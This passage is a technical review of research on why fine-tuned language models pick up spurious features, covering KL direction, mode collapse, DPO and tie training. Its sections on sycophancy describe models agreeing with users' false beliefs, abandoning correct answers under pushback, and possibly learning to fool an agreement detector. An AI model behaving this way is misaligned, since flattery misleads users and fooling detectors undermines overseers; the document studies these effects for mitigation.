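and the other answers keep their old one. The rarer a good answer is under the reference policy, the larger its bonus, and the bonus exactly cancels the reference policy's preference for the anchor.

In the four-response example, the anchor is the correct answer with a date. At β = 0.1, the correct answer without a date gets a reward of 1 + 0.1 · log 4, or about 1.139, and the marker rate falls from 80% back to 50%. If dates earned an extra 0.1 and the threshold were 1, MARA would remove that advantage as well, because it would base the rewards of both correct answers on the anchor's reward. A real model has many more possible answers, and MARA equalises the probabilities of individual good answers, not of groups. If far more good answers had dates than lacked them, most of the target distribution would still be on answers with dates.

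GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a task with two valid answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one run, ordinary training led to a single answer, usually 1, which was also the base model's more likely answer. With MARA, the model learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often in many runs. MARA kept more variety than ordinary training at the same reward, with either direction of the penalty.

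They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with one reward model and evaluated it on separate creative prompts with another. RLOO in the table is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO. The last column estimates how many meaningfully different answers the model gave in ten attempts.

| Model | Reward in training | Reward on test prompts | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
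|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

These gains are less clear than those in the number task. With a forward-KL penalty, MARA raised the number of distinct answers from 3.88 to 4.62, about twice the combined standard error. With a reverse-KL penalty, the increase was within the noise. Neither version restored the variety of meaning the model had before training. In a third test on generating candidate drug molecules, MARA usually found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the standard method but scored about the same on broader measures of variety. None of the three tests measured a spurious feature.

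### Collapse beyond the target

The explanation also doesn't fully account for the results of the number task. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the exact optimum would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, and no run should have come to prefer 2 over 1. Yet some of the collapsed runs ended up giving only 2s, so something during training must have moved those models away from the optimum.

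Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse a model that has one adjustable score per outcome and follows the gradient of the average reward, with no penalty. Let q(i) be the current probability of outcome i, and a(i) its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. The ratio between two outcomes then changes at the rate

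d/dt log( q(i) / q(j) ) = q(i) · a(i) − q(j) · a(j)

Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the more common one gains probability faster, and it speeds up as its lead grows. A small accidental lead early in training can be enough to determine which answer dominates. This could explain why some runs of the number task ended on 2.

When the equation is applied to the four responses with no bonus for dates, the share of correct answers that contain a date rises well past 80%. It is about 93% when 90% of the model's answers are correct, and about 98% when 99% are correct. A marker can therefore appear in almost every correct answer even though the reward ignores it and the model can represent any mix of answers.

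Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable when training maximises expected reward, and that a KL penalty only works against it. That seems too strong for training with a penalty. In the four-response model, any β above zero gives a unique optimum at which dated answers make up 80% of the correct ones. When β is small, though, the penalty pulls only weakly towards that ratio, so a run that stops early may not reach it. The account partly overlaps with the view that direction decides, since q(i) multiplies the advantage only because the average is over the model's own answers, as in the reverse KL. But it doesn't require a limit on what the model can represent.

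Their remedy is to divide the reward of each outcome by the share of sampled answers that reached it, which removes the advantage of being common. They added this to GRPO, kept a KL penalty throughout, and tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid solutions each. The share of valid solutions that the model found rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in reconstructing 3D structures and from 10% to 61% in a task about gene interactions. The method needs a way to recognise when two answers reach the same outcome, which is easy for a puzzle but much harder for an essay. The estimated shares can also be inaccurate when the developer samples few answers per group. With groups of four, the model found only 18% of the causal solutions.

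A limited model can overshoot the target for a different reason, as Dymetman shows with three-symbol sequences over a three-symbol alphabet. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, but the model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so the first symbol cannot directly influence the third. The model can guarantee a valid sequence only by repeating itself. At β = 0.2, 97% of the optimised model's output was the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at β = 0.1, 97% was a single sequence. The target restricted to valid sequences gives about half its probability to the other six, which the model rarely produced.

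In this example, the limited model that best fit the valid sequences under the forward KL still produced varied output, but only 39% of it was valid, compared with about 35% for the reference policy. The direction of the KL and the value of β therefore both matter when the model is limited. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher, Dymetman and colleagues (2025) attribute more of the problem to the reverse KL. They start from the same filtered target and vary the divergence used to approach it.

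### When optimisation amplifies a behaviour

The four-response example assumed a bonus for dates. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a case where such a bonus could come from human judgements. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. People who compare answers may like agreement for its own sake, which would make agreement a spurious feature in the sense used here.

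Their main theorem applies to any behaviour. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if not. With the penalty strength written as β, the change in its rate from the reference policy to the target is

P_target(g = 1) − P_ref(g = 1) = Cov_ref( g, exp(R/β) ) / Z

The covariance is over the reference policy's own answers. A behaviour thus becomes more common if it goes along with a high exponentiated reward among the answers that the model already gives, and less common if it goes along with a low one. If p is the rate of the behaviour under the reference policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(R/β) for answers with and without it, the right-hand side equals

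p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the original four-response example at β = 1, p is 0.5, m₁ is 2.375, m₀ is 1.344 and Z is 1.859. The change is 0.25 · 1.031 / 1.859, or about 0.139, which raises the marker's frequency from 50% to the 63.9% in the table. Dates earn no reward in this example and become more common only because they tend to accompany correct answers. The factor p · (1 − p) means that a behaviour's frequency hardly changes if the reference policy almost always or almost never shows it.

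With a strong penalty, whether a feature becomes more or less common depends on whether answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. With a weak penalty, a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers contain a date, and all of these earn a reward of 1. Of the dateless answers, 90% earn 0 and 10% earn 3. Dated answers have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 2 their share rises from 50% to 55%. At β = 0.5 it falls to 15%, because the dateless answers that earn 3 now make up most of the output. Reducing the penalty can therefore make a shortcut either rarer or more common, depending on whether the highest-reward answers contain it.

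To find out how the bias enters the reward, Shapira and colleagues study pairs of answers in which one agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. They calculate the log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labellers' preferences exactly, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. When the fit is poor, a positive average guarantees that the agreeing answers have a higher mean reward only if it is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

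Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still earn less reward on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, while the tenth wins once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement then wins 63% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are 0.9 · 0.847 − 0.1 · 9.21, or about −0.16, so its average reward is lower. Shapira and colleagues suggest that labellers might favour agreement because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this.

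They did measure whether public reward models give higher rewards to answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 128 answers to each. For half of the answers, system instructions told the model to support the user, and for the other half they told it to be accurate. Across three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

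The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content. An encouraging or confident style could account for part of the gap, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. A second experiment partly avoids this problem by using answers from an ordinary SFT model without such instructions. For each prompt, they sampled N answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on those where it had favoured correction, as the theory predicts for this kind of selection. A public model trained from the same SFT model with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point, though a single pair of models is weak evidence of how often this happens.

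These experiments are more direct evidence about shortcuts than any of the work on collapse, because the behaviour is a spurious feature and the reward gap predicts which way it moves. However, they did not vary the direction of the KL, and selecting the best of N answers involves no gradient training. The results show that the reward can be enough to determine whether a shortcut grows, but not how much the divergence would add.

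The theory also leads to a remedy, a penalty on agreement in the reward. Whenever a prompt contains a false belief, the developer subtracts

λ = max( 0, β · log(m₁/m₀) )

from the reward of each agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy, the resulting one is closest in KL to the original target. It prevents training from adding sycophancy but leaves whatever the reference policy already had. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, which a model under training might learn to fool. They did not test the penalty themselves, but they point to earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when selecting the best of several answers.

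The same formula could in principle apply to dates. In the four-response example at β = 1, λ would be about 0.57, and the penalty would bring the share of responses with dates back to 50%. It would also lower accuracy from 73% to 66%, because most of the correct answers contain dates. At β = 0.1, λ would be about 0.14 and accuracy would stay above 99.9%. Penalizing sycophancy involves no such trade-off on these prompts, since agreeing with a false belief is never correct.

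### What the reward and the reference policy leave open

Researchers testing this view have studied the reference policy less than the reward. In one relevant experiment, *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained models with 150 million parameters on mixtures of maths datasets whose solutions had different styles. Reinforcement learning then amplified one style and suppressed the others. Doubling the amount of one dataset, OpenMathInstruct1, hardly changed the model's mix of styles before reinforcement learning, but during reinforcement learning the model came to write almost entirely in that dataset's style, and its accuracy fell as it switched.

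The result supports the idea that what the model learned earlier affects which incidental features reward-based training spreads. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise concludes from this line of research that one training objective can have different outcomes depending on what pretraining has made available. But the winning style was not always the most common or the most accurate one, so predicting the winner requires knowing how well each style does on each problem, and probably how the training run unfolds, as well as how often each style appears under the reference policy.

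The formulas also have a more basic gap, because they take the reward and the reference policy as given and show only what happens to a feature that one of them already favours. In the four-response example, the final rate of 80% follows from the 0.4 and 0.1 assumed at the start, and the much higher rates with a flawed reward follow from a bonus that was also assumed. The formulas do not explain why earlier training made dates common in correct answers, or why a reward model learned to score dates rather than another feature that fitted the same comparisons equally well.

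## The view that the data and the ease of learning a feature decide

According to the third view, shortcuts come from the training data. Whether a model learns one depends on how often the marker appears in good and bad responses, how closely it correlates with real quality, and how easily the model can detect it. SFT and preference-based fine-tuning may still produce different shortcuts from the same dataset, but this could be because SFT imitates good responses while preference-based methods compare them with bad ones, rather than because of the direction of the KL.

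### Imitation and contrast

The difference is easiest to see in a log-linear policy. This simple model describes each response y by a list of feature values φ(y) and has one adjustable weight per feature:

π_θ(y) = exp( θ · φ(y) ) / Z_θ

One entry of φ(y) could be 1 if the response contains a date and 0 if not. With learning rate η, one step of SFT changes the weights by

η · [ average φ in the example responses − average φ in the model's own responses ]

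For DPO, let θ̃ be the change in the weights since the reference policy, and let Δφ = φ(y_w) − φ(y_l) be the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, show that the loss for one pair becomes

−log σ( β · θ̃ · Δφ )

This is logistic regression on feature differences, and the first training step changes the weights by (ηβ/2) times the average Δφ. If a feature has the same value in both answers, its difference is zero, so the pair has no effect on that feature's weight.

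The table gives the first step for the date's weight in three datasets. The reference policy puts a date in 20% of its answers.

| Dates in preferred answers | Dates in rejected answers | SFT on the preferred answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | +0.70 η | +0.45 ηβ |
| 90% | 90% | +0.70 η | 0 |
| 90% | 100% | +0.70 η | −0.05 ηβ |

SFT never uses the rejected answers, so its step is the same in every row. DPO makes dates more likely in the first dataset and doesn't change their weight in the second. In the third, it makes dates less likely, even though nine in ten preferred answers contain one. RLHF works like DPO here, because the Bradley-Terry formula for training the reward model also uses only the difference between two answers.

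*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives an example from programming in which the preferred program correctly returns the largest number in a list. One rejected program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number but never anything below zero, so it fails when every number is negative. When DPO compares the correct program with the latter, the shared step of picking the largest number cancels, and the update acts only on the faulty lower limit of zero. A rejected answer can therefore be useful even if it shares most of its features with the preferred one. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that DPO has almost nothing to learn from when preferred and rejected answers hardly differ.

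Cancellation doesn't remove a marker that the model already uses. If SFT has taught a model to put dates in most of its answers, DPO on the second dataset doesn't train it to stop. The marker can also become more common without any change in its weight, as in the four-response example from the previous section, where dates increase only because they are correlated with correct answers. In a transformer, the cancellation is also only approximate.

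### Pairs written by two models

How often dates appear in preferred and rejected answers depends partly on the source of the answers. In delta learning, a larger model writes every preferred answer and a smaller model writes every rejected one, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 made part of their preference data this way.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any habit that only one of the two models has will then predict which answer is preferred. Suppose the larger model shows a feature f in a share p_c of its answers, and the smaller model in a share p_r. A classifier that sees only this feature can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

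Acc_f = ½ + ½ · | p_c − p_r |

If the larger model writes dates in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 10%, checking for a date gives the right label 90% of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't change this. Differences can also cancel out in the overall average. If the larger model uses dates 40 percentage points more often in history and 40 points less often in maths, the overall gap is zero in a dataset split evenly between the two subjects, but dates still predict the label with 70% accuracy within each subject.

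Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset in which many models had written the answers and an AI judge had ranked them. They made a second version with the same prompts but answers from a single pair of models, then trained several models on each version with DPO. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model's implicit reward ranks the preferred answer first, was about 27% higher on the single-pair data. But the models trained on that data did worse on benchmarks. The original data raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points.

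The models had become better at telling the answers apart without becoming more capable. Length may have been one shortcut, since the preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in the original dataset. Two pairs of Olmo 2 models showed no such bias, but their data also led to poor results. For one of these pairs, a simple classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold text and hash signs, separated preferred from rejected answers to maths problems with an AUROC of 83%, where 50% is chance. For another pair of models, it reached 100%.

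The explanation is plausible, but Curci and colleagues never changed the formatting alone. The original dataset also had a judge, whose less predictable choices may have lowered reward accuracy. When they used nine models, still without a judge, average benchmark gains were larger than with single pairs for three of the four models they trained, though the judged dataset still gave better results. For Gemma2-2B, the gain rose from 0.8 points with single pairs to 2.0 with nine models.

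Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared imitation and contrast more directly. They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 differently worded objections. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. They then trained the SFT model further in several ways:

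| Further training | Rate of giving up correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO, answers from Qwen3-32B preferred over Qwen3-0.6B | 35% |
| DPO, same answers with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

The prompts, answers and loss function were the same in both DPO runs, so the labels alone account for the difference. SFT on the preferred answers in the full preference dataset raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO. Two of them, ORPO and SimPO, use no reference policy and so have no KL penalty towards one. This suggests that comparing good and bad answers matters more than the divergence.

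A preference for agreement among labellers is unlikely to be the cause here. A model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. But of the two models that wrote the answers, Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers when users objected 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 DPO runs with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates predicted the trained model's rate well (R² = 0.76). Larger models also tended to give up correct answers more often, so some of this correlation may reflect other differences between large and small models.

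Blank and colleagues could not trace the effect to particular examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method ranked as most responsible did not reduce it, and training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce it. A difference spread thinly over a whole dataset is harder for a developer to balance between preferred and rejected answers than a feature like dates.

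### How a spurious feature keeps its weight

Balancing a known marker may not be enough either. Moya and colleagues calculated where DPO training ends in a log-linear policy, assuming that only the core features, those that determine real quality, affect people's preferences. For small values of the margin β · θ̃ · Δφ, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, and the best weights satisfy

Σ θ̃ = (2/β) · μ

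where μ is the average of Δφ, and Σ is the average of Δφ · Δφᵀ, the table of products between feature differences. With one core feature c and one spurious feature s, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ̃_s = (2/β) · ( Σ_cc · μ_s − Σ_cs · μ_c ) / ( Σ_cc · Σ_ss − Σ_cs² )

The first term in the numerator is the mean bias, which is nonzero if the marker's frequency differs between preferred and rejected answers. The second term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, arises when differences in the marker correlate with differences in quality. The marker almost always gets some weight, because the two terms are very unlikely to cancel exactly in real data.

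These equations are the same as those for a least-squares fit with the same target margin for every pair. This helps explain how a marker can be useful to the model even if quality determines every label. Suppose the preferred answer is better by 1 point in half the pairs and by 3 points in the other half. The table gives the resulting weights, in units of 2/β.

| Where the dates are | Weight on quality | Weight on dates |
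|---|---|---|
| Equally common in preferred and rejected answers, whatever the quality gap | 0.40 | 0 |
| Only in the preferred answer in 60% of pairs, only in the rejected one in 20% | 0.38 | +0.12 |
| Only in the preferred answer when the gap is 3, only in the rejected one when it is 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The second row is a case of mean bias. In the third row, dates are equally common in preferred and rejected answers overall, but the model learns to avoid them. A negative weight on dates lowers the margin of the clear pairs and raises the margin of the close pairs, which makes the two margins equal. The weight on dates would be zero in all three cases if every pair had the same quality gap.

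Some margins in these examples reach about 2.5, which is too large for the approximation. If labellers picked the worse answer at random in 40% of pairs, every weight would shrink to a fifth and the largest margin would be about 0.5, but the ratio between the two weights would stay the same. A smaller β would raise both weights by the same factor, so within this approximation the penalty strength doesn't change how much the model relies on dates relative to quality.

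More data from the same source doesn't help, because μ and Σ in the formula are averages over the whole training distribution, and a larger sample only makes their estimates more precise. Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance after training into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part caused by the change in conditions, which doesn't. The second part matters only if the marker's relation to quality changes, so relying on dates does little harm as long as they accompany better answers in use as they did in training.

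They tested this on a small neural network that received quality and spurious features mixed together. The spurious features favoured the worse answer in the test. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the paper, reports that accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was mostly following the spurious features. The formula doesn't strictly apply to such a network, but the result agrees with it.

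### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the data. The developer adds ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and labels one answer in each pair as preferred at random. If m is the margin between the two answers, the average loss on a tie is

−½ · [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

The loss is lowest when m is zero. The two answers are equally good, so quality contributes nothing to m, and the model can lower the loss only by relying less on the features that differ between them.

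Suppose ties make up 30% of the training pairs in the second row of the table above, and exactly one answer in each tie contains a date. The weight on dates then falls from 0.12 to 0.07, while the weight on quality rises slightly, from 0.38 to 0.39. With a single spurious feature, the new weight is at most the following fraction of the old one:

α · v / ( α · v + (1 − α) · v_tie )

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, v is the average squared difference in the spurious feature among ordinary pairs, and v_tie is the same average among ties. In the example, this limit is 0.65 and the actual fraction is 0.61.

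To test the method on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as the building's age and the number of employees were irrelevant, but in training they correlated almost perfectly with quality. The table gives the model's accuracy when the correlation was the same as in training, absent or reversed.

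| Training data | Same | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The loss function was the same in each case, so changing the data was enough to reduce the model's reliance on the irrelevant details. Both sets of ties were the same size, so extra data alone cannot explain the difference between the last two rows.

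A commenter on the blog post objected that adding examples with a weaker correlation seemed "somewhat like cheating". The reply was that a developer doesn't need to identify the spurious features, since ties that differ in many ways should reduce reliance on all of them. The developer must still know which answers are equally good. If even careful judges mistake an impressive answer for a good one, ties based on their judgements will not correct that mistake, though they can still correct errors that people make only when judging quickly.

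Some ties are far more useful than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derive the gradient of a tie's loss, averaged over both possible labels. With d as the difference in spurious features, its size and direction are given by

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

If the model already treats the two answers as equal, the margin m is zero and the tie has no effect. Finding the best ties takes a lot of compute because the choice depends on this gradient and on how the rest of the model adjusts to it. A rule that needs less compute is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score all candidate ties, and choose those with the largest margins in either direction. If the differences follow a Gaussian distribution shaped like that of the training data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 is expected to help about 76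 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2.

They compared this rule with random selection on a similar hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers was always preferred, and it usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. To make a tie, they paired the safe answer with a copy of itself that had no emojis. They again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and reversed the correlation in both tests.

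| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties also gave better results than 750 random ones. The more resource-intensive rule did about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis. In both tasks, the experimenters knew which features were spurious and could change them without affecting quality, which is much harder with ordinary preference data.

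### Features that are easy to detect

The log-linear theory assumes a fixed list of features. A real model also has to extract them from text, and some are much easier to extract than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier image experiments in which models sometimes relied on a less predictive feature because it had a simpler relationship to the label.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to fine-tuning language models in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They proposed that two things predict whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature. One is its extractability, or how easily a classifier can read the feature from the pretrained model's internal representations. The other is the evidence in the fine-tuning data, or how often the examples separate the spurious feature from the one that matters. They found that in supervised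 fine-tuning, models tend to rely on the more extractable feature even when it predicts the label less well.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue the openings of film reviews. A reward model gave higher scores to positive continuations if the prompt contained a certain target feature, and to negative ones if it did not. A spurious feature in the prompt usually appeared together with the target.

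A share p of the training prompts contained only the spurious feature, and the rest were split equally between prompts with both features and prompts with neither. The prompts with only the spurious feature provided the evidence against following it. Prompts with only the target feature appeared only in the test. At p = 0, the two features always occurred together in training, so the model could earn the same reward by following either one.

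Cruz and colleagues measured extractability by description length. For each feature, they trained a classifier to detect it from the model's representations and calculated how many bits were needed to send the labels and the classifier to someone who already had the inputs. A classifier that quickly becomes accurate needs few bits, so a short description means the feature is easy to detect. They then divided the spurious feature's description length by the target feature's, so a ratio below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to detect. The table shows how much evidence the model needed in three such tasks before it got a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature.

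| Target feature | Spurious feature | Ratio | Evidence needed (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| A high rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| An even number of spaces near the start | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |

When the target was easiest to detect, the model did well on these prompts whatever the value of p. When the target was harder to detect, counterexamples needed to make up only 1% of the training data in one task but 50% in another.

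The last figure may overstate what the model learned. With that much evidence, the model's reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have written negative text every time, whether or not the target was present. This would earn a high reward whenever the target is absent, including on prompts with only the spurious feature. On prompts with only the target, more evidence clearly helped in the rating task but not in most of the others.

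These tests directly measured how much models relied on proxies. Models favoured features that were easier to detect both under PPO with a KL penalty, which minimises a reverse KL, and under supervised fine-tuning, which minimises a forward KL. This is evidence against the idea that the direction of the KL alone determines which shortcut a model learns.

However, it is not a controlled comparison of the two directions. Lovering and colleagues trained classifiers, while Cruz and colleagues trained a model to write text. Cruz and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gave more variable results and generalised less well when the target feature was hard to detect. The spurious features they studied were in the prompts, whereas an unnecessary date would be in the answer. They excluded runs that failed to learn the basic task, and their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with only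 124 million parameters.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which it matches the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract and use it. Availability has no agreed mathematical definition. The paper tests neural networks on parity problems, where the model must tell whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and treats the parity of a longer group as less available.

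*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies the idea to training larger language models. Once a model has learned one easy feature of an example, its loss on that example can fall even if it has learned nothing harder. The paper proposes training a small model briefly, finding the examples on which the small model's loss remains high, and including them more often when training the main model. This would help against a spurious marker only if these high-loss examples include enough cases where the marker is misleading.

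The amount of data can also matter, which appears to conflict with the theory of Moya and colleagues. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the rule and the data, so the preferred feature can change as the dataset grows. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and gives the right label 90% of the time, while the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example.

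| Examples | Total length with the shortcut | Total length with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,790 bits | 1,000 bits |

The shortcut gives the shorter description until there are about 1,900 examples, after which the correct rule does. If the two always agreed in training, the shortcut's description would stay shorter no matter how much data the developer collected.

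In the log-linear policy, the model already has access to both features, and more data doesn't change the best combination of them. In the compression account, the correct feature is hard to learn, but a larger dataset can make learning it worthwhile. For preference training, the neural-network experiment favours the log-linear account, because that network also had to extract its features and still did no better with 128,000 pairs than with 2,000.

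## Do real models and training runs meet the theory's assumptions?

The links between SFT and the forward KL, and between reward-based training and the reverse KL, follow from algebra. Using them to predict a model's shortcuts also requires assumptions about the model, the sampling, the code and the length of the training run, several of which often fail in practice.

### Can a large model fit its target?

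The two directions of KL lead to different end points only if the model cannot reach its target. In Minka's two-variable example, the model could not reach it because it chose the date and the explanation independently. A transformer does not have this restriction, because it can take into account everything it has written so far when it chooses each token. It can therefore learn to add a date only to answers that already contain an explanation.

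Fine-tuning could again limit what the model can represent, because developers often save memory by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank adjustment to them. But even a rank-one change to the last layer can raise the scores of date tokens in proportion to one signal in the model's internal state. If that signal indicates whether the answer contains an explanation, the model can link dates to explanations. So low rank alone doesn't recreate Minka's example, though it might matter for a target with many such links.

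Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make weight changes low-rank by itself. In *RL's Razor*, they had full rank under every method. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights, but in these experiments that pattern came from the number format bfloat16, which rounds away very small updates. With 32-bit numbers, the pattern disappeared and performance stayed the same.

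Limited data changes the target rather than the model. Suppose an SFT dataset has 10,000 prompts with one response each, and 90% of the responses contain a date. The standard error of that overall rate is only about 0.3 percentage points. But the target for each prompt is a single response, which either contains a date or doesn't. A model that fitted this target perfectly would memorise the responses. Its behaviour on a new prompt would depend on how it generalises, which neither direction of KL determines, because both measure fit only on the training prompts.

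Reinforcement learning is limited by the number of samples drawn from the model. If the model leaves out the date in 1% of its answers and the developer samples 16 answers per prompt, about 85% of the groups contain no dateless answer. The gradient estimate is still correct on average, but a short run may include very few chances to reinforce dateless answers. Early stopping also matters because Tajwar and colleagues' single-step formulas imply that the two directions take different paths even towards a target that the model could fit.

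With a weak penalty, the target in RLVR is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. On a hard problem, even a large model may be unable to match this target because it can't avoid writing some wrong answers. Minimising the reverse KL then pushes the model towards whatever kind of answer it can most reliably get right, much as Dymetman's limited model came to repeat a single symbol. If answers with dates follow a template that makes mistakes less likely, the model could settle on that template. This is an inference from a very small example, but it seems a more realistic route to mode-seeking than a model being unable to link a date to an explanation.

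Even a limited model may not behave as the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" suggest. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two by minimising the reverse KL, and found that the fit can spread over both peaks. Whether it does depends on how far apart the peaks are. The table gives the best fits to an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1.

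| Distance between the peaks | Best fit, forward KL | Best fit, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Between the peaks, standard deviation 1.80 | Between the peaks, standard deviation 1.71 |
| 5 | Between the peaks, standard deviation 2.69 | Between the peaks, standard deviation 2.39 |
| 6 | Between the peaks, standard deviation 3.16 | On one peak, standard deviation about 1 |

At a distance of 5, the target is only about 9% as high midway between the peaks as at the peaks, but a broad fit that covers the gap still has a lower reverse KL than a fit to one peak. The fit to one peak becomes better at a distance of about 5.6. It misses half of the target, which gives a reverse KL of about log 2, and a broad fit can have a lower value than that unless the gap is very deep. For text, the gap would consist of answers that mix the features of two styles. If such answers are merely uncommon under the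 target, a limited model trained with the reverse KL might keep producing them.

Omura and colleagues blame the entropy term. The reverse KL equals a cross-entropy minus the entropy of the fitted distribution, so it rewards a broad fit. Their variant of DPO, called H-DPO, multiplies the entropy by a factor c below 1. The optimum then becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1/c) · exp( R(y) / (cβ) )

This sharpens the reference policy's preferences. In the four-response example, the reference policy gives the correct answer with a date four times as often as the one without. With c = 0.8, the ratio rises to 4^1.25, or about 5.7, and the share of correct answers with a date rises from 80% to 85%. In tests on Mistral-7B, a factor of 0.95 raised accuracy on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 28.8% to 30.7%. Omura and colleagues did not measure shortcuts, but the formula implies that a method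 that makes training more reliably mode-seeking also strengthens markers the reference policy already favours.

### When DPO matches RLHF

DPO is a maximum-likelihood method, like SFT, but it fits labels instead of answers. Suppose labellers prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability p, and the model's implied probability is σ(m). The average loss on this pair is

−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

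DPO's loss is, up to a constant, a forward KL from the labellers' choices to the model's predictions. The reverse KL enters only through the formula that turns the model's probabilities into rewards, so we can't infer that DPO is mode-seeking from the divergence its loss minimises.

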